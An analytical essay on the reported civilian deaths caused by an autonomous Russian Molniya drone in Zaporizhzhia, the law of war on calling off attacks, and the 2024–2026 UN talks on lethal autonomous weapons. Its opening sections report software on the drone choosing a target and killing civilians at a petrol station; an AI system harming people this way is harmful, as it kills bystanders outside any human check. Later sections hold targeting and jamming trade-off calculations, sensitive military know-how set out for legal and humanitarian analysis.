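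According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises the Times report, operators had sent the drone to that particular petrol station. Near the end of the flight, software selected an object to hit, probably a propane tank, since its makers had reportedly trained it to recognise them. The software then failed to steer the drone round the building, so the drone struck something other than the selected object.

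Ukrainian officials had noticed the weapon before the deaths. It was a version of the Molniya, which Channel 24's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* describes as a cheap winged drone made of plywood, aluminium tubes and foam that carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said in early July that Russian forces were using the autonomous version in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. UNIAN's *Силы обороны впервые сбили российские дроны "Молния" с искусственным интеллектом (видео)* reports that Ukrainian units first shot some down in late June and found them hard to detect. Beskrestnov warned that drone detectors no longer offered protection. Many detectors work by picking up radio signals, and a drone without a radio link may not send any.

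The public evidence that the drone chose its own target is strong but second-hand. 24 Chasa's *Руски дрон с изкуствен интелект сам избрал целта си* reports that this drone's remains contained a camera and a small computer but no antenna for contacting an operator. But The Insider says the computers came from the wreckage of other drones, and Rzeczpospolita adds that Times journalists saw two drones that had failed to explode in earlier attacks. Both report that specialists read unencrypted data from a module, including images of terrain and code listing the kinds of object to attack. The code is better evidence than the missing antenna, especially if it came from the drone that killed the three people.

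*Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop. According to Rzeczpospolita, CSIS analyst Kateryna Bondar said more narrowly that, if the findings proved correct, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Casualty figures also varied. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* counted two dead and nine wounded on the day, while 24 Chasa says that both men died of their injuries later. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* notes that The Guardian reported only one death.

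If the drone had no link, nobody could have called off the strike when it began to miss the petrol station. With a link, an operator watching the dive might have noticed the building in the way and stopped the strike. But a call-off protects civilians only if the person who can use it wants to spare them, and people had already sent this explosive drone to a petrol station in a city. The operator might have seen people nearby and carried on.

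Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, said in September that Ukraine also appeared to have tested fully autonomous weapons in the field, according to Mediafax. In Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*, Beskrestnov says that Russia and Ukraine are both in the early stages of testing automatic target selection in combat.

### What a weapon should do when the link fails

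Someone has to decide in advance what a weapon will do if it loses contact with its operator. It can continue, turn away or destroy itself:

| Default | Military cost | Risk to civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Lowest, because jamming does not stop the strike | Nobody can react to a late arrival or correct a mistake |
| Turn away | The target survives, and the weapon may be lost | Moves to wherever the weapon comes down |
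| Self-destruct | The target survives, and the weapon is always lost | Fragments fall below, but the weapon does not reach the target |

A loitering munition that loses its radio link can go back to circling until the operator answers, and climbing may restore its line of sight. This drains the battery and may alert the target.

For any of these weapons, the age of the operator's last good look at the target matters. Suppose again that civilians arrive at random, once every *T* seconds on average, and stay. Let *C* be the harm from losing a justified strike and *H* the harm from a wrongful one. If turning away is otherwise harmless, it becomes the better choice once the time between the last look and impact exceeds *T* × ln(1 + *C*/*H*). That gives the following limits:

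| Average time between arrivals | *C* is a hundredth of *H* | *C* is a tenth of *H* | *C* equals *H* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 0.6 s | 5.7 s | 42 s |
| 10 minutes | 6 s | 57 s | 7 min |
| 1 day | 14 min | 2.3 h | 17 h |

On a road where someone arrives every ten minutes, a munition attacking a parked supply truck should turn away if the operator last saw the truck more than about 6 seconds before impact. If the target is a mortar that is killing soldiers, the munition could reasonably continue for several minutes without a radio link. At a remote site, continuing may be acceptable even for a target of little value. A single default would therefore be wrong for many missions, and planners could instead set a time limit for each strike. These limits apply only if a person has correctly identified the target, and they do not cover the chance that software has chosen the wrong one.

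Designers also have to allow for brief interruptions in the radio link. If a munition waits 3 seconds for the link to return and then needs 1.7 seconds to turn away, it can't avoid the target when the link drops in the last 4.7 seconds before impact. A shorter wait would save more civilians but call off more strikes because of harmless interruptions.

Turning away also lets an enemy who learns of the default protect a target with a jammer. Suppose that jamming breaks the link in 60 per cent of attacks, 17 seconds before impact, and that the commander keeps launching until 100 munitions have hit their targets. If munitions turn away when the link breaks, this takes 250 of them, and 150 come down somewhere else. If there is a 5 per cent chance of civilians at each of those places, between seven and eight of the diverted munitions will, on average, land among civilians. If munitions continue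 instead, the commander needs only 100, of which 60 arrive without a link. On the road with an arrival every ten minutes, fewer than two of those 60 strikes would, on average, hit someone who arrived after the link broke.

In this example, turning away is safer than continuing only if the chance of civilians at the alternative place is below about 1.1 per cent. That place could be an empty field or the sea, but not an unchecked building. Before launch, a planner who chooses this default therefore has to find a safe place within reach at every stage of the flight, because the operator can't send a new location after the link has failed.

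## Does the law of war require the ability to call off an attack?

The main rules on precautions in attack are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions. Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. But the article doesn't mention weapons in flight, and governments disagree about what it requires of people who have fired something they can't recall, such as a missile with no link or a munition set to continue after its link fails.

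### Article 57, clause by clause

| Provision | Duty | In a strike on a truck |
|---|---|---|
| 57(1) | Take constant care to spare civilians and civilian objects in all military operations | Keep civilians in mind at every stage |
| 57(2)(a)(i) | Do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective | Establish that the tube is a mortar and not an irrigation pipe |
| 57(2)(a)(ii) | Take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm | Consider a smaller warhead, a quieter hour or a weapon with a data link |
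| 57(2)(a)(iii) | Do not launch an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage | Weigh the danger to people nearby against the value of destroying the mortar |
| 57(2)(b) | Cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive | Hold fire, or call off the strike |
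| 57(2)(c) | Give effective warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it | Usually impossible, because the truck would drive away |
| 57(3) | Choose the least dangerous of several targets that offer a similar advantage | Strike the truck on the open road and not in the market |

Under the protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must verify the target, choose the means and weigh the expected harm. The protocol doesn't specify who must cancel an attack, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary explains that this duty applies primarily to the people carrying out the attack. The operator watching a munition's video therefore has this duty, as does a commander who learns of a problem from someone else.

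The law sometimes lets an operator continue where the earlier comparison of harms would favour stopping. A truck carrying a mortar is still a military objective when a boy cycles towards it, so Article 57(2)(b) requires the operator to call off the strike only if it becomes "apparent" that the expected harm to the boy would be excessive compared with the advantage of destroying the mortar. A 1 per cent chance of this is not enough to make it apparent. But attackers must also take feasible steps to minimise harm that would not be excessive. If the munition could circle until the boy had passed, without any military disadvantage, its operator would have trouble justifying the dive.

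Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about their status. An operator who can't tell whether a man beside the truck is holding a rake or a rifle has to count him as a civilian. Article 52 contains a similar presumption for things that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses and schools. It is less clear how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the Article 50 presumption applies only when substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information, and doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops.

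Later weapons treaties define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, taking both humanitarian and military considerations into account, so a precaution can be physically possible but not feasible. A headquarters planning next week's strike can look for a weapon with a data link, but a patrol that is under mortar fire and has only one missile can't. In both cases, investigators have to judge the decision by the information the attackers reasonably had available at the time.

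More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The United States, Israel, Türkiye, India, Pakistan and Iran have not, but many of the same rules bind them through customary law, which is general practice that states accept as law. In a judgment of January 2000, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated Article 57 as custom, partly because no state appeared to contest it. A 2005 ICRC study also found a customary duty to cancel, in civil wars as well as wars between states. The customary rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend the attack, a qualification that Article 57(2)(b) does not contain.

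### If the weapon cannot be recalled

Taken literally, the treaty's wording would require people to cancel an attack even when they cannot. A narrow reading avoids this by limiting the duty to what the attackers can still do. Under this reading, a mortar crew must stop firing when a family walks out of the house beside the target, but the crew has not breached the duty to cancel if a bomb already in the air kills the family. The same applies to a soldier whose Javelin missile is already in flight.

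Long practice supports the narrow reading. Armies have used artillery and unguided bombs since before 1977, and governments do not regard these weapons as unlawful just because nobody can recall them. Finland made a related point in September 2026 at UN talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs. According to a United Nations (2026) transcript, Finland said that every weapon has a point of no return, after which nobody can abort the attack.

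A problem with the narrow reading is that attackers could reduce their legal duties by choosing weapons that give them less information and less power to intervene. An officer may have to call off a missile strike at any time until the last call-off point if the missile has a data link, but has no such duty after launch if it doesn't. And if nobody is watching the target, nothing can "become apparent" to trigger the duty.

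On a broader reading, the law can also limit the choice of weapon. Suppose that planners have a suitable recallable missile, and that civilians may well enter the target area during the flight. If the planners choose a missile that nobody can recall, they may breach the duty to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means. The breach would occur at the planning stage, so being unable to stop the missile later would be no defence. Lawyers apply similar reasoning to precision weapons. Most reject a general duty to use guided bombs, but accept that a particular attack, for example in a town, may require one if it is available.

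This reading doesn't require a data link on every weapon. Suppose a headquarters has to strike 20 sites with missiles that fly for 90 seconds, and only five of the missiles have a link. Five sites are beside a road, and someone arrives at each every ten minutes on average. The other 15 are remote and each get one visitor a day. Assume again that an operator notices everyone and needs 6 seconds to call off a strike. If the headquarters uses the linked missiles at the roadside sites, an average of 0.07 of the 20 strikes will hit someone who arrives during the flight. If it uses them at remote sites instead, the average is 0.7. Both plans use the same missiles, so the planners would struggle to argue that the safer one wasn't feasible.

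Military considerations can still justify a weapon without a link. Jamming may make the link useless, or commanders may need to save their few linked missiles for a more dangerous target. A weapon that nobody can recall may also be the safer choice if its warhead is much smaller. A small glide bomb without a link might endanger only the truck's crew, while a cruise missile with a 450-kilogram warhead could kill people in the next street even if its operator watched the whole flight.

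The duty of constant care may require something beyond the choice of weapon. In the debate recorded by the United Nations, Norway objected to wording that suggested a legal judgement before activation would always be enough. It argued that constant care requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change. Ireland had proposed that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this would be impossible in air defence, where a person may have only seconds. Norway's view was that people need to be able to apply a judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires them to make one, and it didn't read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control.

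Pakistan's delegate explained the disagreement most clearly by distinguishing care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. If the law required only care, a diligent commander would comply with it even when using a weapon that no one could control.

The broader reading is more convincing because it takes account of Article 57 as a whole. Nobody has to do the impossible, as the narrow reading holds, but planners' choices often determine what will be possible later. The two readings lead to the same result in many strikes, because the flight is short, civilians are unlikely to appear or no suitable recallable weapon is available. They differ most for long flights to places where people come and go.

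### Whether a person has to make the decision

Even if the law sometimes requires a means of stopping an attack, software might be able to provide it. At the UN talks, Israel argued that the law regulates the outcome of an attack and does not prescribe a particular process for deciding on it. It said that the law does not require a person to decide on each use of a weapon, because people can also exercise judgement when they design the weapon, set its operating limits and plan its mission.

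Article 57 gives this argument some support. It requires attackers to verify a target but doesn't specify how, and if software could tell mortars from irrigation pipes more reliably than a person, the duty to do everything feasible might even be a reason to use the software. Likewise, a munition that turned away by itself when it detected a child would prevent the harm that the duty to cancel is meant to prevent. Finland told the other delegations that onboard software can abort an attack at any point. That can't be true of the last second or two, since the munition still needs time to turn, but software would save the time that an operator needs to react.

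But the people who "plan or decide upon" an attack can't leave all of its legal judgements to software. Someone has to decide how much civilian harm would be excessive for a particular target, and the answer can change during the flight. Suppose a mortar is firing on a patrol, and planners set a munition to continue its attack if it detects no more than one person near the mortar. If the patrol withdraws to safety after launch, destroying the mortar becomes less urgent, and the same risk to a bystander may become excessive. The munition's camera wouldn't detect this change, but an operator who heard the patrol's radio message could call off the strike.

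In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), legal scholar Tim McFarland treats autonomy as a change in how people control a weapon, because software carries out decisions that people made earlier. He argues that the legal duties stay with people and that autonomy is not in itself incompatible with the law of war. Applied to the duty to cancel an attack, his analysis suggests that people who know they will be unable to intervene must deal beforehand with the events that would otherwise have made them stop, and should not launch the weapon where they can't do so.

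The ICRC takes a similar view of control but draws stricter conclusions. Its delegate told the UN talks that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. The delegate said the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats a conclusion from its December 2025 position paper on autonomous weapons and the law of war. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which using autonomous weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. One reason is that the law protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A soldier may drop their rifle and raise their hands while a munition is diving. An operator who sees this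 must call off the strike if there is still time, but software may not recognise the surrender.

The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day, which is a lawful target while it carries them but may be back in civilian use by the time a weapon arrives. A tank's status is much less likely to change during the flight, so the restriction would remove one of the main reasons for needing to be able to call off a strike, though it wouldn't protect a child who walked up to the tank after launch.

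### The two bombs at Grdelica

The American crew that bombed the Grdelica railway bridge in 1999 could steer its bombs in flight, but the first bomb hit a passenger train that had come into view late. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the war crimes tribunal's prosecutor considered the bridge a legitimate military objective and found that nobody had deliberately targeted the train. It found too little basis to investigate the first bomb, because the person guiding it had very little time to recognise the train and failed to do so.

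That conclusion fits the narrow reading. If the crew had no time to act once the train became apparent, the duty to cancel had lapsed. On the broader reading, an investigator would also examine the planning. The planners used a bomb that the crew could steer, which counts in their favour. But a train is likely to cross a railway bridge, and the duty to take precautions covers tactics as well as weapons. If a second aircraft or a timetable could have warned the crew, the planners may have been obliged to use it.

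On both readings, the crew could still have cancelled or suspended the attack before releasing the second bomb, because they already knew about the train. Whether the law required them to depends on the harm they should have expected and the advantage of hitting the bridge again. They aimed at the far end of the bridge and apparently believed that the train was clear of it. But the bridge was short, smoke hid part of it, and they could have attacked it later. Amnesty International concluded in June 2000 that NATO should have suspended the attack once it was evident that the first bomb had struck civilians.

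The review committee divided over whether the pilot or weapons officer had been reckless in releasing the second bomb, but its members agreed that the incident did not meet their criteria for a criminal investigation. They had to ask whether credible information suggested a crime within the tribunal's jurisdiction, and they considered an unlawful attack a crime only if it was intentional or reckless. A crew can breach Article 57 through carelessness without committing a war crime, so the committee's recommendation leaves open whether the crew broke its duty to suspend the attack.

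### Call-offs in the UN drafts

From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) tried to agree on elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Their drafts show how far governments would go in requiring a way to stop a weapon after launch.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft of 18 December, recommended that states ensure such weapons can be deactivated in a timely manner "and/or" contain mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. The "and/or" would have let a state choose a timer instead of a way to call off the attack. For example, a munition that destroyed itself after 20 minutes would have met the recommendation even if nobody could stop it sooner. If it began diving at a truck after five minutes, the timer would not have protected a boy on the road.

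Paragraph 36 of the draft for the group's last session, which began on 31 August 2026, set out the measures for human control. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep these measures, which included the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon, limits on where, how long and how often it could attack, and a human decision before its target or mission could change. The version that delegations debated that week required that the weapon could be deactivated or neutralised in a timely manner. This wording comes closer to requiring the ability to call off an attack, but it still doesn't specify that a person must give the order.

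The United States objected to "in a timely manner" because the law sets no abstract time limits on how long a weapon may operate. According to the United Nations transcript, the United States preferred a duty to neutralise or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer serves its military purpose. It borrowed this duty from the CCW's rules on mines. The duty would protect people who come across an abandoned munition, but not people near the target of a strike that still serves a military purpose.

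But the United States also proposed a separate clause that describes a call-off more exactly than the December draft. The clause would call for steps to "redirect, suspend, or cancel an engagement" to the extent feasible, and for other ways to monitor the weapon and intervene. The delegation proposed it in response to Ireland's concern that a long time could pass between a human judgement and the weapon's effects. It also pointed out that the group had accepted in 2019 that the law could require intervention where feasible.

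The United States considers the words "to the extent feasible" essential. In its view, three measures are always necessary: using the weapon within a responsible human chain of command, assessing its expected effects, and limiting civilian harm. It does not include intervening during the attack, because that is sometimes impossible. Other delegations disagreed about how firm any of the measures should be. China wanted developers to include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed". The ICRC replied to such proposals that the measures were already a minimum, since some required only that users be able to limit or deactivate the weapon, not that they always do so.

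A United Nations (2026) transcript records that on 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft and asked delegations to treat its paragraph on the factors affecting control as a compromise. The paragraph now contained the words "as feasible". In the discussion that followed, recorded in another United Nations (2026) transcript, Sri Lanka objected that this wording would turn a legal duty into "a discretionary operational preference". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots feared that governments would treat the measures for human control as optional.

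Feasibility already limits several duties in Article 57, so the phrase doesn't necessarily weaken the law. Its effect depends on when people assess feasibility. If they assess it only after launch, calling off an attack is never feasible with a weapon that has no link. If they also assess it when choosing the weapon, the phrase is compatible with the broader reading.

### What survived in the final report

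The group adopted its final report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September, although the official date is 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Another United Nations transcript records the chair summarising it for diplomats preparing the November conference. The report contains a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, prohibitions, measures to reduce risk, and provisions on responsibility. It also requires human judgement and control to ensure that these weapons are used lawfully, and includes measures for exercising both.

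Human Rights Watch reports that the final version also removed references to design and development, ethical considerations, and whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. France told the preparatory meeting that the text also lacked limits on a weapon's ability to change its own mission parameters. Panama regretted the loss of guidance on how to apply human judgement and control in practice.

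None of these accounts mentions deactivation, so they do not show whether that clause survived or the American proposal on cancelling an engagement replaced it. Either way, the report creates no legal duties. It recommends that governments endorse the elements without deciding what kind of instrument they might become.

### Which weapons the UN definition covers

Any clause on deactivation would apply only to weapons that meet the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. Under the December draft, these are systems that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A system could still meet this definition if a person had set the parameters of its targets. By September, the definition in paragraph 25 also referred to a "specific group of targets", and delegations asked what this meant.

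According to a United Nations transcript, the chair explained before the report's adoption that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. A category of targets from which the weapon selects what to attack is not a specific group. Giving a weapon a category to search for therefore does not exclude it from the definition.

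If a patrol watches three trucks stop in a farmyard and sends a munition to attack those three, the munition would appear to fall outside the UN definition because its targets are a specific group. If the patrol instead sends it to find any pickup with a tube in the back, it falls inside the definition because it selects a target from a category. The Pentagon's directive makes much the same distinction between a formation of tanks and a model of tank. Most semi-autonomous weapons would therefore be outside the UN definition, including long-range missiles that nobody can recall. The duty to be able to call off an attack with these weapons would still depend on Article 57 and customary law.

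Weapons with more than one mode are harder to classify. The chair stressed that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its designer's purpose or its main function. A munition that can either attack a target chosen by an operator or search for targets by itself might therefore count as autonomous even on a mission where an operator picks the target. This could affect many loitering munitions, because manufacturers can add an autonomous mode through software.

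Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, spoke next and said it was ready to accept the report on the understanding that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. It added that, because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I, it did not accept the text as proof of customary duties.

Few other participants in the debate wanted constant direct control. China had asked to keep a sentence ruling it out, and Norway and the ICRC agreed that the law doesn't always require it. An operator can also call off an attack without constant control, for example by letting a munition fly itself for 20 minutes and intervening only when a bus stops beside the target. Türkiye's statement therefore conflicts with a demand for constant supervision of every weapon, but not with a requirement that people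 be able to cancel particular attacks when the law requires it.

### Two more years of talks

Russia and the United States both support further work at the CCW, but for different reasons. At the preparatory meeting in September, Russia said it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, because existing law already covers these weapons. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide how to exercise it. The United States wanted experts to explain in more detail how existing rules apply, and asked for several years of work with more meetings each year.

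Supporters of a treaty wanted formal negotiations to start at the CCW's review conference in November. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. Austria warned that another mandate only for discussion would resolve nothing. The ICRC also wanted states to negotiate a binding instrument in 2027.

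By September, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. Around 100 countries backed binding rules at the conference itself, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. The CCW parties decide by consensus, so majority support was not enough.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "develop" an instrument. Anews reports that the expert group has two years to develop it and will recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible,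 while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

Any party can still block binding rules in 2028. A clause on calling off attacks may be easier to agree on than a ban on classes of weapon, since the United States has already proposed such a clause. The parties would find it harder to agree on whether "feasible" covers only what an operator can do after launch, or also the choice of a weapon that someone can stop.
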